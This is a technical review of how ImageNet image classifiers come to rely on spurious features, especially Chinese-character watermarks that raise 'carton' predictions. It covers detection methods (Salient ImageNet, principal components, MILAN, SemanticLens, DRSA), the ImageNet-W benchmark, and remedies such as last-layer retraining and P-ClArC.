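Singla and Feizi don't break the 160 down by type, so the total can't show what share are for text, watermarks or logos. Their examples are mostly objects such as food, flowers, branches and fingers. For "space bar", the workers judged all five units spurious. Some of these units may respond to text, since the other keys on a keyboard have letters printed on them, but this is a guess.

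The design could also have kept watermarks from showing up in the workers' answers. A line of characters across a cardboard box is neither a separate object nor part of the background, and its heatmap lies on top of the box, so a careful worker could have answered "main object".

Ranking by average contribution also places a unit lower when the mark it detects appears on only some of a class's pictures. Suppose a text unit has a weight of 1 and an activation of 2 on marked pictures and 0 on the rest. Its average contribution is 0.84 if 42% of the pictures have the mark, as in the sample of carton photographs, but only 0.1 if 5% have it. With the same weight, a unit that has an activation of 1.5 for the corner of a box in 90% of the pictures contributes 1.35, and a few units like that would fill the top five. Singla and Feizi found more spurious units at ranks four and five than higher up,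 and suggest that a thorough search may need to go further down the list.

The network was a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, which makes a network resist small deliberate changes to the pixels and tends to make its units easier to interpret. This training is unlikely to make the network ignore watermarks, because it covered only changes with a Euclidean norm of up to 3, and a watermark can change an image by much more. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a watermark changes 5% of the image's 150,528 colour values by 0.3 each, the norm of the change is $0.3 \times \sqrt{7526}$, or about 26.

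### Components that vary within a class

A method that looks for differences among the pictures of a class should be better at finding marks that only some of them have. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, built one from combinations of units. For each training image of a class, they listed what every unit in the feature layer contributes to the class output, $\psi_k = w_{ck}u_k$. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these lists vary most. Each direction $v_l$ adds

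$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_k v_{lk}\Big)\,\big\langle \psi(x) - \bar\psi,\; v_l\big\rangle$$

to the class output, where $\bar\psi$ is the class average. The inner product measures how far the image differs from the average along the direction, and the sum converts this into a change in the score.

For example, if two units' contributions exceed the class average by 2 and 1, the score is 3 above average. If the two directions are (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), the first adds 1.4 × 2.2 = 3.08 and the second adds 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08, for a total of 3. The components therefore account for the whole class output, just as the units do.

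In the earlier example, the text unit's contribution has a variance of 0.97 if 42% of the pictures have the mark, compared with 0.20 for the unit that responds to box corners. Even if only 5% of the pictures have the mark, the variance is 0.19, about the same as for the box-corner unit. Neuhaus and colleagues found that one of the components for "hummingbird" corresponds to a bird feeder, which is visible in 15% of the training pictures. Singla and Feizi's method, which selects five units for that class, had missed the feeder.

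Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components with the most variance in each class, synthesised an image for each one starting from plain grey, and kept the ten whose images gave the network the most confidence in the class. One researcher reviewed all 1,000 classes in about 13 hours, marking a component as spurious if the synthetic image mainly showed something other than the class object, the top five training images showed the same thing, and the heatmaps lay mostly off the object. A second person checked the results, which left 322 spurious components in 233 classes.

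That is about 3% of the 10,000 components they inspected, much less than the 14% in *Salient ImageNet*. The later version of *Salient ImageNet* found 630 spurious features in 357 classes. Much of the difference probably comes from the definition, since Neuhaus and colleagues looked only for "harmful" features, which can produce the class prediction even when the object is absent.

They don't give a count for text, watermarks or logos either, but some of the features they name involve writing. "Quill" has a component for handwritten text, "hard disc" has one for labels, and "freight car" has one for graffiti, which often consists of letters. All three are part of the scene rather than laid over the photograph. For "mountain bike", they illustrate a spurious component for forest, whereas Anders and colleagues found a watermark in that class by clustering heatmaps. Here too, requiring heatmaps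 to lie off the object makes watermarks harder to find, at least those that run across the middle of the image.

To confirm that the features matter, Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, which has 75 photographs for each of 100 features. Each photograph shows the feature but not the class object. ConvNeXt-L, a much stronger network than ResNet-50, labelled more than 70% of the handwriting photographs as "quill".

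This is good evidence that text alone can decide a prediction, but the percentage is too high for handwriting in general, because Neuhaus and colleagues included a photograph only if at least two of four ImageNet networks already gave it the class in question. One of the four was a smaller ConvNeXt.

The quill result also shows that a high AUC can be misleading. The AUC here is the chance, computed for each class, that a random validation image of the class gets a higher class probability than a random image with only the spurious feature. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 for "quill". But if real quills got a probability of 0.9 and handwriting got 0.6, the AUC would be 1 and the network would still label every page of handwriting as a quill.

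The same decomposition can be used to weaken a feature without retraining. This method, which the researchers call SpuFix, subtracts $\alpha_l$ from the class output whenever $\alpha_l$ is positive. In their robust ResNet-50, it raised the average AUC over the 100 classes from 0.630 to 0.763, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. The gains were much smaller in ConvNeXt-L and other strong networks.

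### Captions for every unit

Judging whether a unit is spurious doesn't require anyone to name what it responds to, so a count of text units needs descriptions. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, a program that writes a short caption for each unit. It takes the 15 images that activate the unit most, marks the regions $E$ where the unit responds, and looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

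$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term is high if people are likely to describe these regions as $d$. The second lowers the score of descriptions that people use for many different units, with $\lambda$ set to 0.2. Suppose "text" has a probability of 0.20 for these regions and 0.10 in general, while "Chinese characters" has a probability of 0.15 for these regions and 0.001 in general. The scores are −1.15 and −0.52, so MILAN picks the more specific caption.

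To estimate these probabilities, the researchers paid people to describe about 20,000 units in seven networks, with three people per unit. The units include 1,152 channels of AlexNet and 3,904 of ResNet-152, both trained on ImageNet. The researchers did not select units for responding to text, and people could describe them in any words, including "letters" or "logo". Searching the descriptions for such words would probably give the estimate of how common text units are that is least affected by selection bias.

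The main text of the paper doesn't give that count, but it gives a similar one for faces. The researchers searched MILAN's captions for words such as "face" and "nose" and checked the matching units by hand. They found 213 units selective for human faces in networks trained on ordinary ImageNet, and 142 in networks trained on a version with blurred faces. Searching for text units in the same way would require only a different list of words.

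The MILAN paper describes a new ResNet-18 trained on ten ImageNet classes with 1,000 images each. Half the images had the correct class name printed in the top-left corner, so that detecting text would help the network classify them. MILAN's captions for 300 of the 1,024 units examined contained "text", "word" or "letter".

That 29% doesn't indicate the share in ordinary ImageNet networks. Half of this network's training images contained a word that always named the correct class, whereas Chinese watermarks are common on cartons and probably rare in most other classes. The figure may also be too high for this network, because MILAN sometimes describes the surroundings instead of the marked region, and about half of the top images would contain a word by chance if they came from the same dataset.

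The researchers then tested whether the text units did any harm. On test images with a random class name in the corner, the network's accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without planted text. Switching off 13 of the 300 units raised accuracy by 4.9 points, a little under half the loss. When the researchers ranked all the units in the same way but ignored their captions, switching units off in that order gained less than one point, so the captions helped to find the right units.

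The 4.9-point gain is slightly inflated because the researchers used the misleading images to decide where to stop. When they chose the stopping point without those images, the gain was 3.1 points.

However, the order of removal may have limited the gain. The first units removed were those whose removal reduced accuracy least on held-out training images, half of which had the correct name printed on them. A unit that detects the printed name well improves accuracy on those images, so it would have been removed late.

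### Typing in a phrase

MILAN needs a captioning program with its own training data. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for searching a network's units by text. A person types a phrase such as "watermark", and the method ranks the units by how well they fit it. It relies on CLIP, or a similar network, which turns images and phrases into vectors so that the vectors for a picture and a fitting description point in similar directions.

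For each unit, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most (30 are enough for ImageNet) and crops them to the part that matters for the activation. It then averages their CLIP vectors into one vector $\vartheta_k$. The score for a phrase is

$$s(\vartheta_{\text{phrase}}, \vartheta_k) - s(\vartheta_{\text{empty}}, \vartheta_k)$$

where $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\vartheta_{\text{empty}}$ is the vector of an empty phrase, which removes similarity that any text would have.

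Averaging the crops' vectors works well for watermarks on varied photographs. Suppose each crop's vector is the sum of a text part that is the same in every crop and an equally long object part that points in a random direction. The cosine between a single crop and the text part is 0.71. In the average of 30 crops, the object parts mostly cancel and the cosine rises to 0.98. But if all 30 crops show a carton with characters on it, the object parts don't cancel, and the average matches "cardboard box" about as well as "watermark".

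CLIP may add to this confusion because it also associates the watermark with "carton". It could place a watermarked photo of a goldfish closer to "carton" than the same photo without the watermark. A unit that detects only the characters might then come up in a search for boxes.

A text search also returns a best match for any phrase, even one that matches no unit in the network, so the top result for "watermark" is only a candidate. Adding watermarks to clean photographs and computing the unit's AUC would test that unit. The crops should come from the training set, since the validation images of cartons lack the watermark.

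Dreyer and colleagues connect units to classes using each unit's relevance for a prediction, so one can search for text units and keep only those that contributed to "carton". They also describe an audit that doesn't require suspecting a watermark first. The auditor lists the concepts a class should depend on and any known spurious ones, and SemanticLens measures how well each unit fits the two lists. For "carton", the first list might contain cardboard, flaps and packing tape. A unit with high relevance that fits neither list is worth inspecting.

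### Logos

Company logos are common in web photographs, both as watermarks and on products, but there is very little evidence that units in ImageNet-trained networks respond to them. The best evidence is the "alibaba" mark, which contributes to VGG-16's carton output, but no one appears to have traced this effect to a unit. The mark is also a name in Latin letters, so a general detector for Latin text might explain the effect.

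The label component for "hard disc" is another possible case, since manufacturers usually print their logo on the label. But the component might depend on the label's white rectangle, small print or barcode instead.

The evidence for Chinese characters is much stronger, since it includes specific units in three networks that respond to random characters.

Part of the gap may arise because different Chinese watermarks share the same kinds of strokes, so learning to detect one helps a network detect the others. Logos can have much less in common, as with a bird-shaped emblem and a star-shaped one. A network would be more likely to learn a particular logo that is frequent in one class than to develop a general logo detector, and a test with randomly chosen logos could miss a unit that detects only that logo.

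A better test would place a mark known to be in the training data, such as "alibaba", in its usual corner of clean photographs. The controls would be the same photographs with either random letters in the same typeface or a scrambled version of the mark. If a unit responded much more to the original mark than to either control, that would be good evidence that it detects that logo.

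## ImageNet-W: how much a watermark changes the predicted class

A unit can respond strongly to Chinese characters while the network's predicted labels stay the same. To measure the effect on predictions, Li and colleagues laid the same watermark over every photograph in ImageNet's validation set and recorded how far accuracy fell in ResNet-50 and a range of other networks. They call this test set ImageNet-Watermark, or ImageNet-W.

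### Factory names in training, none in validation

Li and colleagues suspect that the correlation between cartons and factory or contact names exists across the web, not only in ImageNet. They found similar watermarks on carton pictures in LAION, a public collection of up to two billion captioned web images. They present the shortcut as newly discovered, although Anders and colleagues had already described the mark in VGG-16.

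ResNet-50 labels 48% of the 50 validation cartons correctly, compared with 76% of all validation photographs. Li and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the missing watermark, which is plausible, but cartons may also be harder to classify than most objects. The wrong labels for clean cartons include "printer", "modem" and "paper towel", all things that come in boxes. One could test the watermark explanation by training a network without the watermarked cartons and checking whether it labels clean ones more accurately.

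### The overlay and the two measures

The overlay is the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times, six characters in all, in white at half opacity. The line runs across the middle of the image and, at font size 36 on a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, spans nearly the full width. It is much fainter on a typical product photograph, which has a white background, than on a dark scene.

Li and colleagues mainly use two measures:

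$$\text{IN-W Gap} = A_{\text{marked}} - A_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{Carton Gap} = A^{\text{carton}}_{\text{marked}} - A^{\text{carton}}_{\text{clean}}$$

$A$ is accuracy over all 50,000 photographs, and $A^{\text{carton}}$ is accuracy over the photographs of cartons alone. The IN-W Gap is negative if the watermark lowers overall accuracy, and the Carton Gap is positive if it raises accuracy on cartons. A network that ignored watermarks would have both gaps close to zero.

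The Carton Gap is measured on only 50 photographs, so each one is worth 2 points. Accuracy on the clean photographs also limits how large the gap can be. ResNet-50 classifies 24 of the 50 clean cartons correctly, so its Carton Gap can't exceed +52, while a network that classified 45 correctly couldn't exceed +10 however much it relied on the watermark. A smaller Carton Gap in a more accurate network may partly reflect this limit.

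### From 76.1% to 49.4%

The watermark lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 percentage points, so the network loses about a third of its correct answers. Its accuracy on cartons rises by 40 points, from 24 of 50 photographs classified correctly to 44. The table shows results for some of the other networks, in percent or percentage points.

| Network and training data | Clean accuracy | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap | Rise in average carton probability |
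|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.1 | −26.7 | +40 | +7.56 |
| ViT-B/32, ImageNet | 75.9 | −8.7 | +34 | +1.20 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet | 79.6 | −6.2 | +34 | +0.82 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's data | 76.5 | −4.4 | +12 | +0.01 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 72.7 | −4.9 | +12 | +0.03 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 77.9 | −3.6 | +16 | +0.03 |
| Average of the main comparison | 78.6 | −10.7 | +26.7 | +1.74 |

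The average Carton Gap and ResNet-50's accuracy loss both happen to be 26.7. The averages depend on which networks one includes. Seven of the 19 networks in the main comparison are versions of ResNet-50, and these have the largest accuracy losses.

ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, a transformer, are useful to compare because they were trained on the same photographs and are equally accurate on clean ones. ViT-B/32 loses a third as much accuracy when the watermark is added, but its Carton Gap is only three photographs smaller. The transformer evidently learned to link the watermark with cartons too, but the watermark rarely overrides the other evidence when the picture shows something else.

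Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a separately collected validation set with ten photographs per class. With the watermark added, ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.1 points, but it recognised seven more of the ten carton photographs. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the original 50 carton photographs.

CLIP was tested zero-shot, meaning that it compared each photograph with the class names and had no further training on ImageNet. The watermark still led it to classify six to eight more cartons correctly. Watermarks in LAION could explain this for the versions trained on LAION, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the original CLIP's training data.

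Six photographs is a small sample, but if the watermark had no consistent effect, six label changes would all be to "carton" about one time in 64. On ImageNetV2, two of the CLIP networks did not predict "carton" more often with the watermark, although their average carton probability on those pictures rose. The evidence that CLIP uses the watermark is fairly good, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

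*From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP is more robust to spurious correlations when it classifies zero-shot from class names than when it uses a linear classifier trained on its features. That fits the small zero-shot Carton Gaps, though the study didn't use ImageNet-W. CLIP did much worse with misleading written words.

### Transformers trained in 2026

More recently trained models still depend on the watermark. Van der Wal, Strisciuglio and Azzopardi (2026), in *Inhibited Self-Attention*, trained small transformers from scratch on ImageNet, three times each. The standard ViT-S/16 lost 10.0 points on ImageNet-W and had an average Carton Gap of +28.7.

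They were testing a change to attention, the step in which a transformer computes how much each image patch draws on every other patch. Standard attention gives every patch a positive weight. Their version also computes a second set of weights, largest for the least related patches, and subtracts it from the first. Weights that come out negative end up close to zero.

With this change, the Carton Gap of ViT-S/16 fell by the equivalent of less than one photograph, to +27.0. In DeiT-S, a similar transformer trained partly on another network's outputs, it fell from +28.7 to +23.0, or about three photographs. The loss of accuracy shrank slightly in both models.

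The Carton Gap of the standard ViT-S/16 had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, or about three photographs, across networks with the same design and training data. A difference of that size between two single networks is therefore weak evidence about their designs. The improvement in DeiT-S is more credible because the runs varied less, but three runs of each version are too few to be confident in it.

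(*SwordBench* also uses the name ImageNet-W for its own watermark test, whose results aren't comparable with these.)

### How much of the loss goes to "carton"

The probabilities suggest that misclassifying watermarked photographs as cartons accounts for less than half of ResNet-50's 26.7-point drop in accuracy.

With the watermark, the average carton probability is only about 7.6%. If the accuracy loss came entirely from photographs whose predicted class changed to "carton", those photographs would make up at least 26.7% of the set, and their average carton probability would be at most 29%. A class can be the top prediction at 29%, but the top class usually has a higher probability.

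If "carton" has an average probability of 50% to 70% on the photographs where it is the top prediction, it can be the top prediction on at most 11% to 15% of all the photographs. ResNet-50 would have mislabelled about a quarter of those anyway, so "carton" predictions explain at most 8 to 12 points of the accuracy loss. This estimate is rough because Li and colleagues don't report how many photographs ResNet-50 labels "carton".

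The contrast is much sharper for CLIP. In the version trained on LAION-400M, the watermark raises the carton probability by 13.8 points on photographs of cartons but by only 0.03 points over the whole set. Cartons make up one photograph in a thousand, so they account for about 0.014 of those 0.03 points. The watermark can lead CLIP to choose "carton" for a box it was unsure about, but rarely for an unrelated object such as a goldfish.

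### Other words and other scripts

Some of the loss must come from the overlay hiding or disturbing the object. Li and colleagues also tested ResNet-50 with other text, which gives some idea of how much of the loss this explains.

| Overlay | IN-W Gap | Carton Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times (ImageNet-W) | −26.6 | +40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | −12.3 | +34 |
| Chinese, the numerals one to six | −6.1 | +22 |
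| Japanese, "shortcut" | −2.7 | +18 |
| English, "shortcut" | −6.4 | +8 |
| Latin letters, a to l | −5.5 | +4 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | −7.8 | +4 |

The Arabic and Latin overlays lower accuracy by 5.5 to 7.8 points but add only two to four carton predictions, so most of the drop is probably unrelated to the carton shortcut. A reasonable first guess is that any line of text across the middle of an image lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 6 to 8 points.

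The ImageNet-W overlay may lower accuracy by more than that, because its characters are denser. Its six characters have 57 strokes in total, while the numerals have 19.

The Carton Gap seems to depend on how closely the script resembles the training watermarks. Occlusion can't easily explain it, because hiding part of a box should make it harder to recognise. The Japanese overlay lowers overall accuracy the least and still gains nine cartons, whereas the row of Latin letters lowers it twice as much and gains two.

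How much a watermark reduces accuracy depends heavily on its appearance, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Two lines of six Chinese characters in the same font differ by a factor of four in how much they reduce it. Their conclusion that a watermark's presence matters and its content doesn't is therefore right only about meaning, since the overlay doesn't name a factory. They chose the wording for ImageNet-W partly because it had the larger effect, so the 26.7-point drop is closer to a worst case than to the effect of a typical watermark.

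"Carton" accounts for an estimated 8 to 12 points of the loss, and the general effect of text for 6 to 8. Some of the remaining loss, roughly 7 to 13 points, may come from the denser strokes, and some may come from photographs being classified as other classes that respond to Chinese text, such as "broom" and "apron".

### Retraining only the last layer

Li and colleagues object to the obvious remedy, deleting the watermarked training pictures, because nobody has labelled them and an automatic detector might work for English watermarks but miss Chinese ones. Many of the pictures also come from Chinese shopping sites, so deleting them could make the network worse at recognising objects from China. The lack of labels is a serious obstacle for all 1.28 million training pictures, but a person could label the "carton" pictures, of which there are at most 1,300, in an afternoon.

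The researchers left the pictures in and changed what the network learns from them. They froze ResNet-50's feature layer and everything before it, and retrained only the last layer, whose weights and biases turn the 2,048 features into class outputs. As a baseline, they retrained this layer on ordinary ImageNet pictures. The baseline loses 25.4 points on ImageNet-W and has a Carton Gap of +30, compared with +40 for the original network. Extra training without any remedy therefore reduced the gap by 10 points, or five photographs.

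Watermark augmentation, like the method that Anders and colleagues tried on VGG-16, adds marks to training pictures. The marks are random Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters in random numbers, sizes and positions. The augmentation reduced the accuracy loss from 25.4 to 5.8 points and the Carton Gap from +30 to +14, while accuracy on clean photographs hardly changed (from 76.4% to 76.3%). The remaining loss is about as large as the loss that Latin letters cause in the original network, which suggests that most of it comes from the text covering or disturbing the object.

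Li and colleagues also wanted to reduce the network's reliance on texture and background. Their method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains four last layers on the same frozen features: one on ordinary pictures and one each on pictures with altered watermarks, textures or backgrounds. A further classifier estimates which kind of alteration $d$ a picture $x$ has, and the ensemble weights the four sets of class outputs accordingly:

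$$s_c(x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, s_c^{(d)}(x)$$

The ensemble lowered the Carton Gap to +10, with an accuracy loss of 6.2 points. Its advantage over watermark augmentation is only two carton images, and its accuracy loss is slightly larger. Its main benefit is that it also improves the results for texture and background.

### When a remedy for one shortcut strengthens another

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* reports that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut often increases its reliance on another. For watermarks, the main example is texture augmentation, which repaints pictures in the style of various artworks so that the network has to rely more on shape. When Li and colleagues used it to retrain the last layer, the Carton Gap rose from +30 to +36.

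It is reasonable to expect this because the repainting preserves contours, including the strokes of the characters. It can even make a faint watermark on a white background easier to see.

The rise itself is weak evidence, since it amounts to three photographs. Several methods that don't target texture gave similar values in the same setting: +34 for Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures, and +38 for AugMix, which combines random distortions. A ResNet-50 trained entirely on repainted pictures has a Carton Gap of +52, against +40 for the ordinary one. But its clean accuracy is only 60%, so it may simply have had more cartons left to gain. (For a ResNet-50 trained with Mixup, the paper gives accuracy losses of both 18.6 and 12.3 points, another reason not to read much into small differences.)

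Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a simple explanation of the effect. In his model, the object and each shortcut have a strength $s$, and the classifier is right if

$$s_{\text{object}} + \sum_{\text{agree}} s_j - \sum_{\text{disagree}} s_j > 0$$

where the sums run over the shortcuts that agree and disagree with the correct label. Say the object has a strength of 2, the background 2.5 and the watermark 3. With a helpful background and a misleading watermark, the total is 2 + 2.5 − 3 = 1.5, and the answer is right. If training removes the reliance on background, the total is 2 − 3 = −1, and the answer is wrong. The worst case still improves, from 2 − 2.5 − 3 = −3.5 to −1.

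Alavi tested the idea on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, some with "© PHOTOSTOCK" across them, rather than on ImageNet-W. He fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. In the training data, the background agreed with the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. Removing the model's reliance on the background lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing its reliance on the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. With both removed, accuracy on the worst group was 98.2%.

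Texture augmentation increased the accuracy loss on ImageNet-W only from 25.4 to 25.9 points. If the same mechanism were strong in ImageNet, the loss should have increased clearly, because a goldfish's texture, for example, would no longer help to outweigh the watermark.

### Where the dependence sits

Retraining the last layer can't change how any unit in the feature layer responds. If a watermark raised a text unit by 4 before retraining, it still does afterwards. Suppose that unit's weight to "carton" was 1.5, and "goldfish" was ahead by 5 without the watermark. The watermark then added 6 to the carton score, and "carton" won. If retraining lowers the weight to 0.3, the watermark adds only 1.2, and "goldfish" stays ahead.

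Watermark augmentation recovered 19.6 of the 25.4 lost points in this way. For most of the photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong, the features must therefore still have contained enough information to identify the object. Most of the harmful dependence is thus in the original last layer's weights, and the text physically hiding the object can explain only a limited part of the loss.

The features also still contain the watermark. Last Layer Ensemble depends on this, because the classifier that estimates the kind of alteration uses the same frozen features. When Li and colleagues removed that classifier and averaged the four last layers, the accuracy loss rose back to 17.8 points and the Carton Gap to +36. The ensemble works largely by detecting the watermark and switching to weights that rely on it less.

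Retraining the last layer can help only if the network has already learned to represent the object. In the bird experiment, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining the whole network. Alavi also trained a smaller network from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four artificial marks that each agreed with the label 95% of the time. Retraining that network's last layer reached only 19.0% on the worst group, compared with 71.3% for full retraining. The marks were easier to learn than the animals, so the network's features represented little else. ResNet-50, by contrast, had to tell 1,000 classes apart, and a watermark could help with only a few of them.

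The features still seem to affect how strong the dependence is. Li and colleagues tested four networks, one convolutional and three transformers, that were pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. They compared two versions of each, one with only the last layer trained on ImageNet and one with the whole network trained on it. In all four networks, the Carton Gap was three to seven photographs larger when the whole network was trained on ImageNet.

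The last-layer remedy also works better in some networks than in others. Li and colleagues applied the ensemble to three transformers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. It reduced the Carton Gap from +24 to +6 in the smallest and from +22 to +12 in the middle one, but only from +30 to +28 in the largest. In the largest network, the accuracy loss over all classes still fell from 3.5 to 1.1 points. The new last layers largely stopped the watermark from disrupting other predictions, but it still raised accuracy on cartons by nearly as much as before.

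## One channel or many: the carton watermark as a direction in VGG-16

Retraining ResNet-50's last layer weakened the watermark's effect on predictions but left the features unchanged, so they still respond to the mark. That response could come from a few dedicated channels, like unit 154 of ResNet-18, or from a combination of channels that each look unremarkable. Testing one channel at a time can miss such a combination, which matters for counting text units or switching them off.

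### A direction made of two channels

In a hypothetical layer with two channels, channel 1 responds to busy texture and to watermarks, while channel 2 responds only to the texture. The table shows their activations on three photographs, with and without a watermark.

| Photograph | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 1 minus channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B, clean | 5 | 5 | 0 |
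| C, clean | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| A, marked | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| B, marked | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| C, marked | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Channel 1 has an AUC of only 0.67, because differences in texture between photographs change its activation more than the watermark does. Channel 2 does not respond to the watermark and has an AUC of 0.5, but it measures how much of channel 1's activation comes from texture. Subtracting channel 2 from channel 1 therefore separates the marked photographs from the clean ones perfectly.

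A set of weights such as (1, −1) is a direction in the layer. Scaled to length 1, it becomes $v = (0.71, -0.71)$. The component of an image's activations $x$ along $v$ is $v^\top x$, which in this example is 0 for every clean photograph and 1.41 for every marked one. A single channel is a direction with one weight equal to 1 and the others equal to 0.

In VGG-16, a well-chosen direction captures the evidence for a class better than any one channel. Chormai and colleagues tested this in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, using 50 ImageNet classes and the tenth of the network's 13 convolutional layers, which has 512 channels. They kept one direction per class, traced its share of the class output back to the pixels, and removed patches of the image in order of relevance. The faster the class output falls, the better the direction captures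 what the network relies on.

The direction chosen to carry the most relevance got 5.36 on their score (lower is better), compared with 7.67 for the most relevant single channel and 9.28 for a random direction. "Carton" was not one of the 50 classes, and the test concerns all the evidence for a class, so it doesn't show that the watermark is spread over several channels. The results do suggest that searching only single channels is risky.

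### Holding one direction fixed

P-ClArC, the companion to the fine-tuning method that Anders and colleagues tried on the carton watermark, removes a mark by fixing one direction. It starts from two sets of images of the same class, with and without the mark. A linear classifier (a support vector machine) learns to separate their activations in some layer, and its weights, scaled to length 1, give $v$. The network then replaces every activation vector $x$ in that layer with

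$$h(x) = (I - vv^\top)x + vv^\top z$$

where $z$ is the average activation of the clean images. Only the component along $v$ changes, as in the fine-tuning method, which sets it to the average for marked images instead. The next layer begins by taking weighted sums, so one can build the change into its weights and the network needs no extra step.

Anders and colleagues point out that this relies on a strong assumption, that all other concepts lie in directions perpendicular to $v$. If the assumption holds, clean images hardly vary along $v$, and the formula leaves them almost unchanged. The two-channel example meets this condition, since all three clean photographs have a component of 0 along $v$.

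Even there, the removal is incomplete, because the best direction for detecting the mark is (1, −1) but the mark moves activations along (1, 0). The formula changes the marked photograph B from (7, 5) to (6, 6), not back to (5, 5). If the carton output depends on channel 1 with a weight of 1, the watermark added 2 to that output before the removal and still adds 1 afterwards.

Fixing the component along (1, 0) instead would remove the mark completely, because channel 1 would be 5 for every image. But it would also change the clean photograph A from (2, 2) to (5, 2) and C from (8, 8) to (5, 8), erasing the texture information in channel 1.

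### P-ClArC on ImageNet

Anders and colleagues applied P-ClArC to VGG-16 at three depths, using 100 ImageNet classes. Their examples include a laptop lid shown from the same angle in many pictures, the grey border in "mountain bike", and the mannequin heads in "stole" (a kind of shawl), but not the carton watermark.

To simulate the mark, they added $v$ to the activations of every image. The table shows the effect on the mannequin heads when $v$ is added at one of the middle layers. The values are average class outputs, after dividing each image's outputs by its largest one.

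| | Correct class | "Stole" |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| With $v$ added | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| With $v$ added, then P-ClArC | 0.87 | 0.11 |

On images without the added $v$, P-ClArC changed these averages by at most 0.03.

The recovery is unsurprising, because a projection that deletes the component along $v$ necessarily deletes anything added along $v$. Adding $v$ raised the output for "stole", which is more informative because it shows that the direction represents something the network associates with that class, though this could be the shawl as easily as the mannequin.

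Anders and colleagues recognised the problem and used heatmaps of the linear classifier to check what $v$ had captured. Marks that always occupy the same pixels, such as the laptop lid, were clearest in an earlier layer, while the mannequin heads, which vary in position and pose, were clearer in a later one.

Some pictures of stoles have rounded corners, and all of those show the same person in the same blue stole. When P-ClArC was used to suppress the corners in the later layer, it mainly reduced the relevance of the stole and even increased that of the corners. The same could happen with cartons if the watermarked pictures also share, for example, a plain white background, because the classifier could learn the background instead of the watermark.

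The other failure came from a network that classifies faces as male or female and uses shirt collars as a sign of "male". The researchers fitted $v$ on photographs of men, and it was less precise on photographs of women, in one case identifying long hair as a collar. A watermark direction fitted on cartons might likewise work less well on goldfish, where it would be most useful. Fitting it on photographs of many classes, with characters added to the images, would reduce both problems.

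### Dividing the carton output among four subspaces

P-ClArC needs someone to sort the images first. Using the direction along which activations vary most avoids this step, but that direction need not match the mark. Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the airplane pictures in CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, and trained a network on the dataset. Ranking the airplane pictures along the direction of greatest variation found the patched ones hardly better than chance.

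Chormai and colleagues look for directions that matter to the class output. They divide the layer into $K$ subspaces, each a set of directions perpendicular to those in the others. If the columns of $U_k$ are the directions of subspace $k$, its relevance is

$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)^\top (U_k^\top c)$$

where $a$ holds the channels' activations and $c$ holds each channel's relevance divided by its activation. In the two-channel example, let the class output equal channel 1, so that $c = (1, 0)$. For the marked photograph B, the direction $v$ then has a relevance of 1 and the direction perpendicular to it has 6, which add up to the output of 7. The subspaces always share out the whole relevance of the layer in this way.

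There are endlessly many ways to divide a layer. The method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), chooses the one that maximises

$$\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\big(R^{+}_{k,n}\big)^2\right)^{1/4}\right]^2$$

where $R^{+}_{k,n}$ is the relevance of subspace $k$ for example $n$, with negative values set to zero. Squaring rewards subspaces that are highly relevant for some examples, and the small exponent outside penalises solutions in which one subspace takes everything.

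Suppose there are two subspaces and four images, each image with a total relevance of 4. If one subspace accounts for all the relevance in the first two images and the other for all the relevance in the last two, the objective is 2.83. If each subspace accounts for half the relevance in every image, it is 2, and if one subspace accounts for all the relevance in all four, it is 1. The objective therefore favours using one subspace for images where the prediction relies on the box and the other for images where it relies on the characters.

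For "carton", the researchers used 500 training images and divided the 512 channels' activation space into four subspaces of 128 dimensions each. They started from a random division and improved it step by step. Nothing in the procedure specified watermarks, but when the researchers viewed one heatmap per subspace, the fourth clearly highlighted the Chinese characters wherever they were easy to see.

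The researchers also labelled a sample of 100 training images by hand. In that sample, the fourth subspace's relevance separated watermarked cartons from the others better than the distance to any of four clusters of ordinary heatmaps did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to heatmap clustering, because the researchers used plain k-means and the watermarked images were at the centre of two different clusters, so neither cluster could identify all of them.

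### Subtracting the watermark's share

To suppress the watermark's effect, Chormai and colleagues subtracted only the part of the fourth subspace's relevance above its average for carton training images from the carton output. If the average is 2 and a watermarked picture of a safe has a relevance of 5, the carton output falls by 3. They did not subtract the average because the subspace also contains some legitimate evidence, much of it against "carton".

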